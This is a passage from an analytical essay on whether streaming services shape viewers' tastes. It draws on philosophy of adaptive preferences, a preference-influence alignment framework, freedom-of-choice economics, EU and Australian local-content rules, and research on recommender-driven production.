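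Nussbaum never defines an adaptive preference. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) reconstructs a definition from her early work, by which a preference is adaptive if the person who holds it fails to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. All of Nussbaum's examples also involve unjust deprivation.

Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that was formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we believe the person might change after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The definition comes from her 2011 book and is quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. Khader drops nearly all of Elster's account, since on her definition adaptive preferences need not be irrational or unconscious,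 or involve downgrading anything. She had already concluded in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009) that we can't identify adaptive preferences without a theory of what is good for people.

Khader and Nussbaum agree on that much, but they disagree about where the theory should come from and about the people it describes. According to Terlazzo's review, Khader finds Nussbaum's way of drawing up the list elitist and would start instead with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing, then work out the details with the people concerned. Khader also takes Nussbaum to believe that deprived people generally stop wanting what is good for them. Khader thinks this happens only in some parts of their lives and that they can still choose reasonably among bad options. Terlazzo thinks this is a good point but doubts that Nussbaum or the others Khader criticises had missed it.

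Ruth's taste probably isn't adaptive on either account. Nussbaum's list includes play and the use of the imagination, but a fan of reality shows can still value both, and the taste doesn't prevent a flourishing life. Both theories come from work on poverty and oppression, which are much more serious than a limited choice of television.

Khader's list of common mistakes is more useful here. It includes "psychologizing the structural", which means treating a choice as someone's considered preference when she is making the best of a bad situation. If Ruth still prefers crime dramas, anyone who concludes from her viewing that she loves reality shows is making this mistake. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes a related objection to the whole literature on adaptive preferences, that people who make do with poor options need not have deformed preferences. If Ruth is making do, nobody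 has to decide whether her taste is tainted. The service could satisfy the preference she already has by making some crime dramas.

### Would she endorse it?

Other philosophers leave the judgment to the person. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. If someone also wants that desire to be the one she acts on, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but she wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt's "wanton" has no second-order volitions and "does not care about his will", as quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory* from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi.

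If Ruth watches reality shows every night but wishes something else moved her, her taste fails Frankfurt's test. It passes if she is glad to be a fan. She may well have no opinion, as people often don't about television, and then the test is inconclusive.

Frankfurt's test mostly ignores how a desire was formed, so a hypnotist could defeat it by giving Ruth both the taste and the gladness. But Frankfurt also writes, in a sentence quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, that a person can feel a lack of freedom when she realises that her will matches her volitions "only [by] a happy chance" and not through her own doing.

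In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman made a desire's history central to whether a person is autonomous with respect to it. Mele quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). First, the person didn't resist the desire's development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

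A later version depends on what the person would think now if she knew how her taste was formed. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, she isn't autonomous in it. Disliking the process isn't enough, since people can think their parents were too strict and still accept how they turned out.

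To disavow a trait is to feel that it constrains you like an outside force, and to want to resist it and get rid of it. Because disavowal is a strong reaction, Ruth can pass Christman's test without endorsing her taste wholeheartedly, even if she regards it with irony. Christman also requires that people be able to change the traits they reject.

If Ruth learns why her service dropped crime dramas, she might be annoyed with the company but love reality shows as much as before. Her taste would then pass Christman's test. It would fail if she came to see it as something the company did to her and wanted to be rid of it. Christman's two versions of the test can also give different results. Five years ago, Ruth might have resisted becoming a fan of reality shows if she had seen it coming, though she doesn't mind now. That would count against her taste on the 1991 conditions but not on the later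 ones. If she does want her old taste back, she will need to watch crime dramas, which her service no longer offers.

### Asking people how they want to change

A viewing log contains almost none of the information that these tests require. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that recommenders learn it. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, and they distinguish four cases, here applied to Ruth:

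| | Ruth likes reality shows | Ruth dislikes reality shows |
|---|---|---|
| She likes that about herself | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She dislikes that about herself | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

What she watches is evidence about the column, but it says little about the row.

People also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. People generally welcome changes in their tastes that come from their own learning, and object when an outsider deliberately changes them without permission. Ashton and Franklin think a good recommender would respect these preferences, and that it would be wrong either to trap people in tastes they want to leave or to push them into tastes they don't want. They therefore reject attempts to limit every change a recommender causes,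 and criticise a proposal to penalise changes that random recommendations would not have produced.

A recommender might warn a viewer that a series is likely to change her tastes and ask whether she minds, much as film ratings warn people about violence. It could also tell her what it has inferred, for example that she loves 1970s musicals. If she says she doesn't, it can treat the evenings she spent watching them as an anomaly.

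Ashton and Franklin ran no experiment, and their proposal leaves several questions unanswered. They concede that researchers use "preference" for moods and beliefs as well as rankings. The service would have to predict how a series will change a given person before asking for that person's consent, and Ashton and Franklin don't explain how it could. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but admit that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first and then change the person's other preferences with their approval. Their methods also apply only to titles that the service can recommend, so Ruth can't give or withhold consent to the absence of a crime drama that nobody made.

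### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give similar ideas a mathematical form. Researchers usually understand AI alignment as making AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. Kanwal and Tran object that this treats preferences as fixed when the system is helping to form them. Their model tracks the person along with the world:

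$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, m_t), \qquad s_t = (x_t, \theta_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ combines the state of the world $x_t$, the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and her beliefs $b_t$ at time $t$. The formula gives the probability of each possible next state. The system takes an action $a_t$, and $m_t$ is the design of the interaction, such as how a screen presents the options. All five affect what the person wants next. Her preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.

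The system should maximize her estimated well-being over the whole period, within five limits. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, meaning general rules about which ways of changing a person are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin use the term differently, for preferences that belong to each user.

| Limit | What it would measure | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference, added up over time | How to separate the layers, how to score conflict, how much to tolerate |
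| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied she is, at the end, with the way things went | How to find out, and which parts of the past count as changeable |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences are from what they would have been under a baseline system | The baseline, the measure of distance, the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences | How to estimate the error |
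| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much she can still shape her own future | A formula that covers preferences and beliefs, and a threshold |

Bounded influence comes closest to asking where a taste came from. If $\pi$ is the system's policy and $\pi_0$ the baseline, the limit is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

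where $d$ is a measure of distance. Put Ruth's liking for reality shows on a scale from 0 to 100, and say that it would have stayed at 30 under the baseline. In fact it rises by 4 points a year and reaches 50 after five years. The yearly gaps are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which add up to 60. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 15, the service breaks the limit in the fourth year.

Kanwal and Tran mean $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how *fast* preferences change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. A sudden jump from 30 to 45 in the first year would stay within $\delta_{\max}$, but the slow drift eventually exceeds it.

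The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is a simpler recommender with the same catalogue, Ruth would have found mostly reality shows there too, and would have come to like them nearly as much. The measured influence would be close to zero, even though the company had changed her taste a great deal through the shows it made. Detecting that influence would require a baseline with a different commissioning policy as well. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open, suggesting that minimal intervention may suit some settings and that the right comparison in education might be a human tutor.

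Adaptation can improve the score for inner coherence. Suppose Ruth thinks of herself as someone who loves good writing, but spends her evenings on shows with hardly any. If she persuades herself that scripted drama is overrated, the conflict between her identity and her habits disappears. Reflective endorsement might not catch this either, because Ruth makes the judgment at the end of the five years, after she has adapted, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when it is made. Epistemic integrity would count against a service that had misled her about crime dramas, but it would not detect a desire that faded without any false belief.

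A system has to respect all five limits at once, so bounded influence might rule out what the other four allow, if the baseline is good. Kanwal and Tran call their limits one possible set and treat the undefined parts as open research questions. They have not tested the framework on real users.

### The reflecting self has a history too

Tests of endorsement rely on Ruth's own judgement, and five years of reality shows may have shaped her standards along with her tastes. Colburn illustrates the problem with Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If higher-order desires have authority, she should suppress her reluctance, yet the reluctance seems more her own than the wish to obey. Checking whether all her desires fit together doesn't help, because, as Christman noted in 1991, a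 person could be manipulated so thoroughly that they all do.

Christman answers that reflection doesn't count if something has disabled it, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that left someone hardly any chance to raise questions. Colburn applies the test for covert influence at every level, so the wife's wish to obey may itself turn out to be adaptive. These replies handle brainwashing fairly well but are less helpful for Ruth's case, since nobody has disabled her reflection. She has seen so few recent crime dramas that she has little to compare her favourites with, and she could sincerely approve of her taste and still be wrong about what she would enjoy most.

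Reflection can also lead people to disown desires they really have. Christman gives the example of Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin. When he reflects, he remembers that he is married and a Christian, and mistakes his love for a relative's concern. Similarly, a viewer may call reality shows a guilty pleasure mainly because educated people look down on them. A recommender that relied on what she said would show her documentaries she doesn't enjoy.

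Hayek's objection to Galbraith also applies to historical tests, since every taste has been influenced by something. But neither Christman nor Colburn requires a taste to be free of influence. Christman grants that nobody is self-made, and Colburn's independence condition excludes only a particular kind of influence. A reader who knows she got her love of Austen from school has no reason to give it up.

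Deciding how to tell people their own history is harder. A company could tell Ruth that it stopped catering to people like her, or that it made what most subscribers seemed to want. Both descriptions of the decision would be true, but she might disavow her taste after hearing one and keep it after hearing the other. Christman's test could be as sensitive to wording as people's judgements were in a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Kanwal and Tran cite. People in that experiment favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, though the odds were identical.

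The final objection is that the view is paternalistic. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect we owe people. The first is letting them live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum provides for by wanting governments to offer opportunities that people may decline. The second is recognising people's preferences as valuable even when they conflict with an official list of goods. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum fails to show this second kind of respect, and that the criticism also applies to Khader. Khader replies to critics of intervention that outsiders should settle both the aims and the means together with the people concerned, though she admits that people who really don't want to flourish are a difficult case for her.

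Frankfurt and Christman are less exposed to the charge because they leave the verdict to Ruth. A service could still misuse their tests by predicting that she would disavow her taste and hiding the shows for that reason, which would replace her judgement with a guess about it. But even if her taste is a plain case of sour grapes, the company can keep showing her the programmes she enjoys and still be honest about its record, as long as it doesn't cite her enjoyment as proof that it was right to stop making crime dramas.

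## The view that the range of options is what matters

When Ruth's service stopped making crime dramas, she lost the chance to watch new ones, whether or not she came to love reality shows. Some economists would judge the service by such losses. They look at what people could have chosen because a company that controls the options and some of the influences on taste can produce satisfied customers fairly easily. This approach is also practical, since nobody has to find out whether subscribers always liked thrillers or picked up the taste from the service. In either case, a catalogue of thrillers and comedies offers more choice than the same thrillers alone.

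### Why an unused option might matter

The economist Amartya Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but the person fasting could have eaten, and Sen thinks any account of how well they are doing should record the difference. Ordinary economic theory leaves it out, because it values an option set $S$ only by the best thing in it:

$$V(S) = \max_{x\in S} u(x)$$

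If a service could predict perfectly which title each subscriber would pick tonight, it could hide every other title and, by this formula, no subscriber would lose anything.

Sen disagrees for two reasons. People with more options are more likely to find something good, and choosing also has value in itself. A viewer who is offered only a thriller can't choose it over a comedy. The argument that choosing has value in itself is stronger for food or work than for television, where few people would miss a title they were never going to pick.

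### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), looked for a way to compare option sets by the freedom they offer. Write $A \succsim B$ for "$A$ offers at least as much freedom of choice as $B$", with $\succ$ for more freedom and $\sim$ for the same amount. The ranking must be transitive, so if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. It must also satisfy three axioms:

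- Sets with a single option all offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone: $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$.
- Adding the same new option $z$ to two sets doesn't change how they compare: $A \succsim B$ if and only if $A\cup\{z\} \succsim B\cup\{z\}$.

Each looks harmless, but together they leave only one possible ranking:

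$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options in $A$. Freedom of choice becomes a matter of counting.

Suppose $t_1$ and $t_2$ are political thrillers so similar that viewers mix them up, and $n$ is a nature documentary. Neither $\{t_1\}$ nor $\{n\}$ offers a choice, so $\{t_1\} \sim \{n\}$. By the third axiom, adding $t_2$ to both sets gives $\{t_1,t_2\} \sim \{n,t_2\}$. Two nearly identical thrillers would then offer as much freedom as a thriller and a documentary, which is absurd. The third axiom is at fault, because $t_2$ adds much more to $\{n\}$ than to $\{t_1\}$.

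Sen objected that counting options also makes three dreadful ones as good as three wonderful ones. Pattanaik and Xu, among others, later took account of how much the options differ. But somebody has to decide how different two programmes are. Netflix's researchers estimate this from viewing records, which the company's recommendations helped to shape.

The rankings also don't reflect why an option is missing. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, notes that they leave out "negative freedoms", usually understood as freedom from interference by others. In these rankings, a comedy that executives turned down counts the same as one that nobody thought of.

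### Flexibility for uncertain tastes

In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave a reason to value extra options that does depend on preferences. Someone who doesn't know what she will feel like watching next month should want to keep several kinds of programme available. If $s$ is a possible mood, $p_s$ its probability and $u_s(x)$ her enjoyment of option $x$ in that mood, a menu $A$ is worth

$$V(A)=\sum_s p_s \max_{x\in A}u_s(x)$$

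Here is an invented viewer:

| Mood | Probability | Enjoyment of a comedy | Enjoyment of a thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| Dark | 40% | 2 | 12 |

The thriller alone is worth 7.2 to her (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12), and the two programmes together are worth 10.8 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12), so the comedy adds 3.6. An identical second thriller would add nothing, so this approach avoids the problem with counting options.

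In Kreps's model, the same person chooses the menu and later chooses from it, and the menu has no effect on her moods. Neither is true of a streaming service. Suppose the service offers her only thrillers for a year, and the probability of a dark mood rises to 90 per cent. The thriller alone is now worth 11.2, more than both programmes were worth before, so by this calculation dropping the comedy was an improvement. Bringing it back would add only 0.6.

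A defender of flexibility can reply that we have no grounds for comparing 12 units of enjoyment in one mood with 10 in another. Her choices between menus reveal only the products $p_s u_s(x)$, so they can't distinguish frequent mild enjoyment from rare intense enjoyment. That undercuts the case for the thriller-only service, but it also leaves no way to show that the wider menu was better. We could instead judge the menus by the moods she would have had without the service's influence. That requires a baseline, which Kanwal and Tran left open in their limit on influence.

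### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden's approach doesn't require stable preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he wanted to keep consumer sovereignty without assuming that people's preferences are coherent. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he writes that each person, at every choice, should have the opportunity "to satisfy whatever preferences he then wants to act on". The person regards future preferences as their own, even if they don't yet know what these will be. Tastes that people cultivate on purpose count like any others.

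Sugden values markets because producers have an interest in supplying whatever people will pay for, "whether their reasons for wanting it are good, bad or non-existent". In his 2004 model, rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational, and the resulting economy meets the criterion.

A catalogue chosen by forecast can fail Sugden's standard even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose a courtroom comedy would cost $12 million to make, and two million subscribers would each pay $8 to see it. Together they would pay $16 million, so by Sugden's standard they should be able to get it. But if all of them would otherwise keep subscribing and watch something else, the comedy would not add to the service's audience, and the service has little reason to make it. A rival could sell it to them separately, but would first have to find out that they want it.

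The criterion also becomes easier to meet as tastes adapt. After years without courtroom comedies, the same people might pay only $4 each. The comedy would then bring in $8 million, less than it costs, and the service could choose not to make it without failing Sugden's test. According to Godden's review of Sugden's 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden holds that more opportunity is better for a person than less. But the market has to supply only what people are willing to pay for, and the supplier may have influenced what they are willing to pay for.

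Christian Schubert, whose criticism prompted Sugden's paper, would ask whether people can try out and learn new preferences. Sugden answers by comparing a supermarket, which has everything you normally buy and a wide, unexciting range of other things, with a niche shop that has only products you have never tried. Most people would do their weekly shopping at the supermarket, so Sugden concludes that learning new preferences is a secondary concern.

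That argument is persuasive for groceries, but a streaming service that restocks according to last year's viewing may offer fewer and fewer unfamiliar titles. Schubert's question is better suited to such a service. *Taking psychology seriously*, which examines Sugden's idea of agency, also treats the criterion as a step in the right direction but one that doesn't go far enough.

Another objection is that too many options overwhelm people. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, shoppers were less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 kinds than after seeing six. Sugden replies that later research has not replicated the result, and that Amazon and Wal-Mart have thrived by offering enormous ranges.

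### Programmes you may never watch

Governments act on something like this view when they require services to support local programmes. One justification is that these programmes are merit goods, a term the economist Richard Musgrave introduced in the 1950s for things, such as education, that people would consume too little of if left to themselves. This justification is in tension with a concern for open options, because a government has to decide which programmes have merit. An official Australian paper from 2020, quoted in the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 32, 2025-26*, defends local quotas partly because stories end up "reflecting, shaping and challenging our perceptions". Critics worry about the same influence on people when it comes from a streaming company.

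The other justification is that people value works they don't watch. They may want to keep the option of watching later, or be glad that films in their language exist. In the 1990s Trine Bille Hansen asked Danes what they would pay in tax for the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen. The total at least matched its public subsidy, although only a small minority attended in a given year. People can exaggerate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, but an estimate based on a viewing log would assign the theatre no value for anyone who stayed at home.

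### The European Union's 30 per cent

Since a 2018 revision, the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has required on-demand services to fill at least 30 per cent of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. Services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt, as the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)261* (2024) explains. Under 2020 guidelines, services calculate the share by counting titles, and each season of a series counts as one title.

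So the rule has the same weakness as Pattanaik and Xu's ranking. An old film that the service licensed cheaply counts as much as a new season of an expensive drama. A service can also comply by offering subscribers fewer options. If 200 of its 1,000 titles are European, it can reach 30 per cent either by adding 143 European titles or by removing 334 non-European ones.

Most countries missed the September 2020 deadline for writing the directive into national law, but by the time of a report by ERGA (2024), the group of European media regulators, only one had not fully done so. According to CEPA's *Au Revoir Lupin*, Netflix had reached 30 per cent in almost every European market by April 2022, while Amazon Prime Video and Disney+ had not yet done so across Europe. CEPA thinks the rules and local tax incentives led streaming companies to produce more in Europe. That may be right, but Netflix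 was expanding abroad anyway, and nobody knows what its catalogue would have looked like without the quota.

More recent figures come from the European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability*, which uses data from June 2025. European works made up 46 per cent of the different titles on offer in the EU but only 32 per cent of "presences", a measure that counts a title once for every catalogue it appears in. American works made up 33 per cent of titles and 48 per cent of presences. A typical European film therefore exists somewhere but is missing from most people's option sets. The European share of presences on subscription services was also 32 per cent, close to the legal minimum, though an average can't show whether each service complies. (The Observatory's "European" covers 46 countries. EU works alone made up 23 per cent.)

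There is little good evidence on whether such rules increase investment. ACT (2023), a study for European commercial broadcasters, found no clear correlation between additional local-content rules and investment, and Frontier Economics' *Stimulating Screen Production Investment*, written for Netflix, describes the evidence as limited. Both the broadcasters and Netflix have reasons to oppose new obligations. Countries with strong film industries may also be more likely to adopt strict rules, so comparing countries would prove little either way.

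The 2018 rules still apply. The European Commission had planned to propose a revision in the third quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Audiovisual and media policy*. On 23 November the Commission postponed the revision to the first quarter of 2027, as Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026) reported.

### Australia's spending rule

Australia regulates spending rather than titles. The Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment* Act (2025), which took effect on 5 December 2025, applies to services with at least a million paying subscribers in Australia. Each must spend 10 per cent of its programme budget for Australia, or 7.5 per cent of its Australian revenue, on new local drama, documentaries, and children's, arts or educational programmes. New Zealand programmes also qualify, but ordinary reality shows don't. A service has two further years to make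 up a shortfall, after which it can face a penalty of up to ten times the amount it originally owed.

The Parliamentary Library points out that the law doesn't oblige a service to carry any Australian programmes. It probably won't raise spending much either. The government estimated that services would have to spend A$175 million to A$200 million a year, and they were already spending an average of A$193.4 million on the relevant genres, so the law would mainly stop them from cutting back.

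Spending more doesn't necessarily widen the range. In the year to June 2024, five services spent $225.2 million on 55 Australian commissions, compared with $219.2 million on 67 the year before, according to IF Magazine. *Data shows increase in subscription video service spending on Australian content* (2025), from the media regulator ACMA, reports that the five services' spending on commissions rose by $91 million the following year, while the number of commissions fell to 41. Average spending per commission rose from about $4.1 million to $7.7 million, partly because one service invested heavily in a feature film. This was before the law, but a service could comply with it by funding a few expensive productions. The chief executive of Free TV, which represents commercial broadcasters, fears that the rule will push up production costs for everyone else.

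Eight services, including Netflix, Disney+ and the Australian company Stan, must comply for 2026. Their first reports are due on 15 February 2027, according to ACMA's *Voluntary reports from SVOD providers about their Australian content*, so there are no results yet.

### Options nobody sees

Only a small part of Netflix's catalogue gets a prominent place on any subscriber's home screen. Subscribers can search for an obscure film they have heard of, but a film they would love and don't know exists is effectively unavailable to them.

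A study of discoverability for the European Commission (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly accept that "being available is no longer enough". Citing the same study, Creatives Unite's *Available but invisible* (2026) reports that nearly 80 million of the 184 million tracks on music streaming services in 2023 were played fewer than ten times each. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking would count all 184 million as options for listeners. Many of the rarely played tracks may appeal to hardly anyone even with good promotion, so the figure doesn't show how much people are missing.

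The EU's prominence rule is meant to deal with this, but it leaves services a lot of freedom. The directive's preamble suggests a section for European works, a search filter or banners, but subscribers may never open the section or use the filter. CERRE's *Reform of AVMSD* (2026) notes that more viewers now also reach programmes through outside platforms. A service's own home screen therefore covers less of what they see.

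Prominence is also scarcer than catalogue space. A service can add a Slovenian drama to its library without removing anything, but it can put the drama at the top of the screen only by displacing another title. Showing it there to everybody uses the space on many people who will never watch it, while showing it only to likely fans relies on the same predictions of taste that the range view was supposed to avoid.

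### One budget, two catalogues

Commissioning raises the same difficulty, because money spent on one programme can't be spent on another. Nearly everyone who values options agrees that adding a title to a catalogue without removing any improves it, but a commissioner with a fixed budget usually has to choose between catalogues that each contain something the other lacks.

With $100 million, a service could make one fantasy series or 33 stand-up specials at $3 million each. Counting titles favours the specials, however alike they are. A measure of variety might favour the series if the service already has plenty of comedy. Kreps's method requires the probability that subscribers will want fantasy next year, and Sugden's requires an estimate of what they would pay for it. Both require the commissioner to forecast subscribers' tastes, and most of the evidence would come from what they watched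 on the service before.

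## Do forecasts narrow or widen what gets made?

A commissioner who has to divide one budget can hardly avoid forecasting, so it matters whether forecasting widens or narrows the catalogue. If it widens the range of programmes, people's choices reveal more about what they want, which strengthens the view that a service serves people by giving them what they choose. If it narrows the range, an accurate forecast is weaker evidence that the service is serving people, and they lose options whether or not they notice, which strengthens the second and fourth views. The answer matters less for the view about how tastes form, though someone like Ruth needs a varied catalogue to find out what else she might enjoy.

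Forecasts can widen what gets made by revealing an audience for an odd series that no executive would have backed on instinct. They can also narrow it by steering budgets towards the same few safe subjects. Most of the evidence concerns what people watch or hear, because a rejected programme leaves no viewing record.

### The hits that nobody expected

Music offers the best evidence on what forecasts miss. Digital recording and distribution made it much cheaper to release a song, and the number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) estimated how much listeners gain from such an increase. The figures below come from their 2016 working paper. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that the gain is "substantially more" than the usual estimate.

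Suppose a song would earn $y$, and a label's estimate of this is

$$y' = y + \nu$$

where $\nu$ is the label's error. The label releases the song if $y'$ exceeds the cost of releasing it, $T$. If labels made no errors, a fall in cost from $T$ to $T'$ would add only songs that earn between $T'$ and $T$, all of them less popular than anything already on sale. When labels do make errors, some of the added songs turn out to be hits.

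Take nine songs that would sell 100, 60, 40, 20, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 thousand copies, and a label that can afford to release three. With perfect foresight it picks the first three, and releasing the other six later adds 48,000 sales. With a poor forecast it might pick the songs that sell 60, 20 and 5 thousand. Releasing the rest then adds 163,000, because the biggest hit was among the rejects. (This ignores competition between the songs, which Aguiar and Waldfogel's model includes.)

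"Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products" estimates demand from digital sales in 17 countries in 2011. It then predicts the appeal of each new song in the United States from facts a label would have known before release, such as the artist's past sales, genre and record company. These predictions explained 32 per cent of the variation in appeal. If the two-thirds of that year's new songs with the lowest predicted appeal, about 90,000 songs, had not been available, listeners would have lost $10.09 million in value beyond the price they paid. If the two-thirds that actually were the least popular had been removed instead, listeners would have lost $0.51 million, about a twentieth as much.

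The second figure corresponds to the "long tail" benefit of an online shop, which can stock obscure products that a local shop has no room for. The first is so much larger because people turned out to love some of the songs that had looked unpromising. Both sums are small compared with the $7 billion that Americans spent on recorded music that year, partly because listeners in the model still have more than two million other songs.

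The ratio of about 20 hardly changes with assumptions about how readily listeners swap one song for another, but it depends heavily on the quality of the forecast. If the predictions explained 43 per cent of the variation instead of 32, the ratio would fall to 7.6. Labels may well forecast better than a model that knows only the artist's track record, because they have also heard the songs. But although the major labels sign the most promising artists, independent labels have released a growing share of the best-sellers since 2000.

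Aguiar and Waldfogel did not study streaming services, so applying their findings to a buyer who funds only likely hits is inference. Such a buyer resembles the music industry when releasing a song was expensive. It probably rejects some projects that would have been hits, and the worse its forecasts are, the more of these it rejects. Its forecasts still beat picking at random, so this is no reason to ignore them. Listeners gained because the music industry could afford to release more songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the cost of the least promising release fell from about $1,800 to $19. Few streaming services could afford that many extra dramas, so the argument for making more attempts is strongest for cheap programmes whose appeal is hard to predict.

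The study also measures popularity, so it provides little evidence about variety. The missed hits might all have been love songs much like the ones the labels released.

### When producers specialise

Netflix decides what to fund, but on YouTube or Spotify most producers make what they like and then compete to be recommended. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such producers will make different things rather than all making the same thing.

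In their model, a list of numbers $u_i$ describes how much user $i$ values each feature, such as comedy or suspense. A matching list $p_j$ describes how much of each feature producer $j$ puts into a product. The recommender shows each user the product with the highest score $\langle u_i, p_j\rangle$, calculated from the two lists as in Netflix's model. A producer's profit is

$$(\text{number of users won}) - \lVert p_j\rVert^{\beta}$$

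The length of the vector, $\lVert p_j\rVert$, stands for quality, and its direction stands for genre. The exponent $\beta$ determines how steeply costs rise with quality.

In a simple example with two viewers, Carla values only comedy and Dan values only drama. A pure comedy of quality $q$ costs $q^\beta$ and can win only Carla. A comedy-drama with the same amount of comedy and an equal amount of drama can win both viewers, but costs $2^{\beta/2}$ times as much. If $\beta$ is 1, that is 1.4 times the cost for twice the audience, so every producer makes comedy-dramas. If $\beta$ is 4, the comedy-drama costs four times as much, so producers do better to specialise. The two strategies do equally well when $\beta$ is 2.

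For two groups of equal size whose tastes differ by an angle $\theta$, the threshold is

$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

Carla and Dan have nothing in common, so the angle between their tastes is 90 degrees and the threshold is 2. If their tastes were closer, at 60 degrees, the threshold would be 4. Below the threshold there is only one genre. Above it, producers can't coordinate, so they spread over an endless range of blends instead of dividing neatly into comedy and drama.

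The general condition covers any number of users. Everybody making one genre is a stable outcome if and only if

$$\max_{y\in S^\beta}\prod_i y_i \;=\; \max_{y\in \bar S^\beta}\prod_i y_i$$

Each $y$ in $S^\beta$ lists how much every user would value one product that costs at most 1, with each value raised to the power $\beta$. $\bar S^\beta$ also includes mixtures, which are averages of those lists. A single genre survives only if no mixture scores higher than the best single product when we multiply the entries in each list together. For Carla and Dan, the best single product scores $2^{-\beta}$ and an even mixture of comedy and drama scores $1/4$, so the mixture scores higher when $\beta$ exceeds 2, the same threshold as before.

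The design of the recommender affects this condition, but the number of producers does not. Jagadeesan and colleagues applied the model to 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. Specialisation became more likely as they let the recommender use more features to describe people and films. In this model, a more detailed forecast of taste widens supply, because a crude one makes people's tastes look alike. When producers converged on one genre, they put more into the features that were cheap to make.

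Specialised producers face less competition within their genre, so they can make a profit, whereas producers who all make the same genre make none. With Carla, Dan and two producers, each producer's expected profit when $\beta$ is above the threshold is $1 - 2/\beta$, or half the value of one viewer when $\beta$ is 4. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that this weaker competition could lower quality, and they leave the overall effect on users for later work.

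The model assumes that tastes are fixed and that the platform knows them perfectly. In practice, producers compete to match the recommender's estimate of what people like, including its errors. Producers can also publish whatever they choose, but a studio that pitches to Netflix needs approval first, so a commissioner with a narrow forecast could fund a single genre even where producers would rather specialise.

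### Rewarding variety in advance

Recommenders usually add variety by rearranging a finished list so that similar items don't sit together. This does little for what creators make next. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, propose choosing the scoring rule with the creators' reactions in mind. They assume that creators alter their work to raise its score, up to the point where further changes cost more than they gain. The system then looks for the scoring rule $f$ that maximises

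$$\text{accuracy}(X) + \lambda \cdot \text{variety}(X^f)$$

Here $X$ is the present set of items and $X^f$ is the predicted set after creators have adapted to the rule. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the platform will give up for variety. Each creator appeals to a somewhat different group of users, so the system can adjust its estimates of those users' tastes so that creators gain by becoming more different from one another, without anyone paying them to.

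Eilat and Rosenfeld tested this on Yelp reviews of 1,520 restaurants by 236 users. They retrained the recommender ten times and simulated how the restaurants would change after each round. When changes were cheap to make, the results were:

| What the system rewards | What happened to variety |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Fell by about 40% |
| Accuracy, with the list rearranged afterwards | Slightly better than accuracy only |
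| Accuracy and the variety of present items | Kept about 80% |
| Accuracy and the variety of future items | Doubled |

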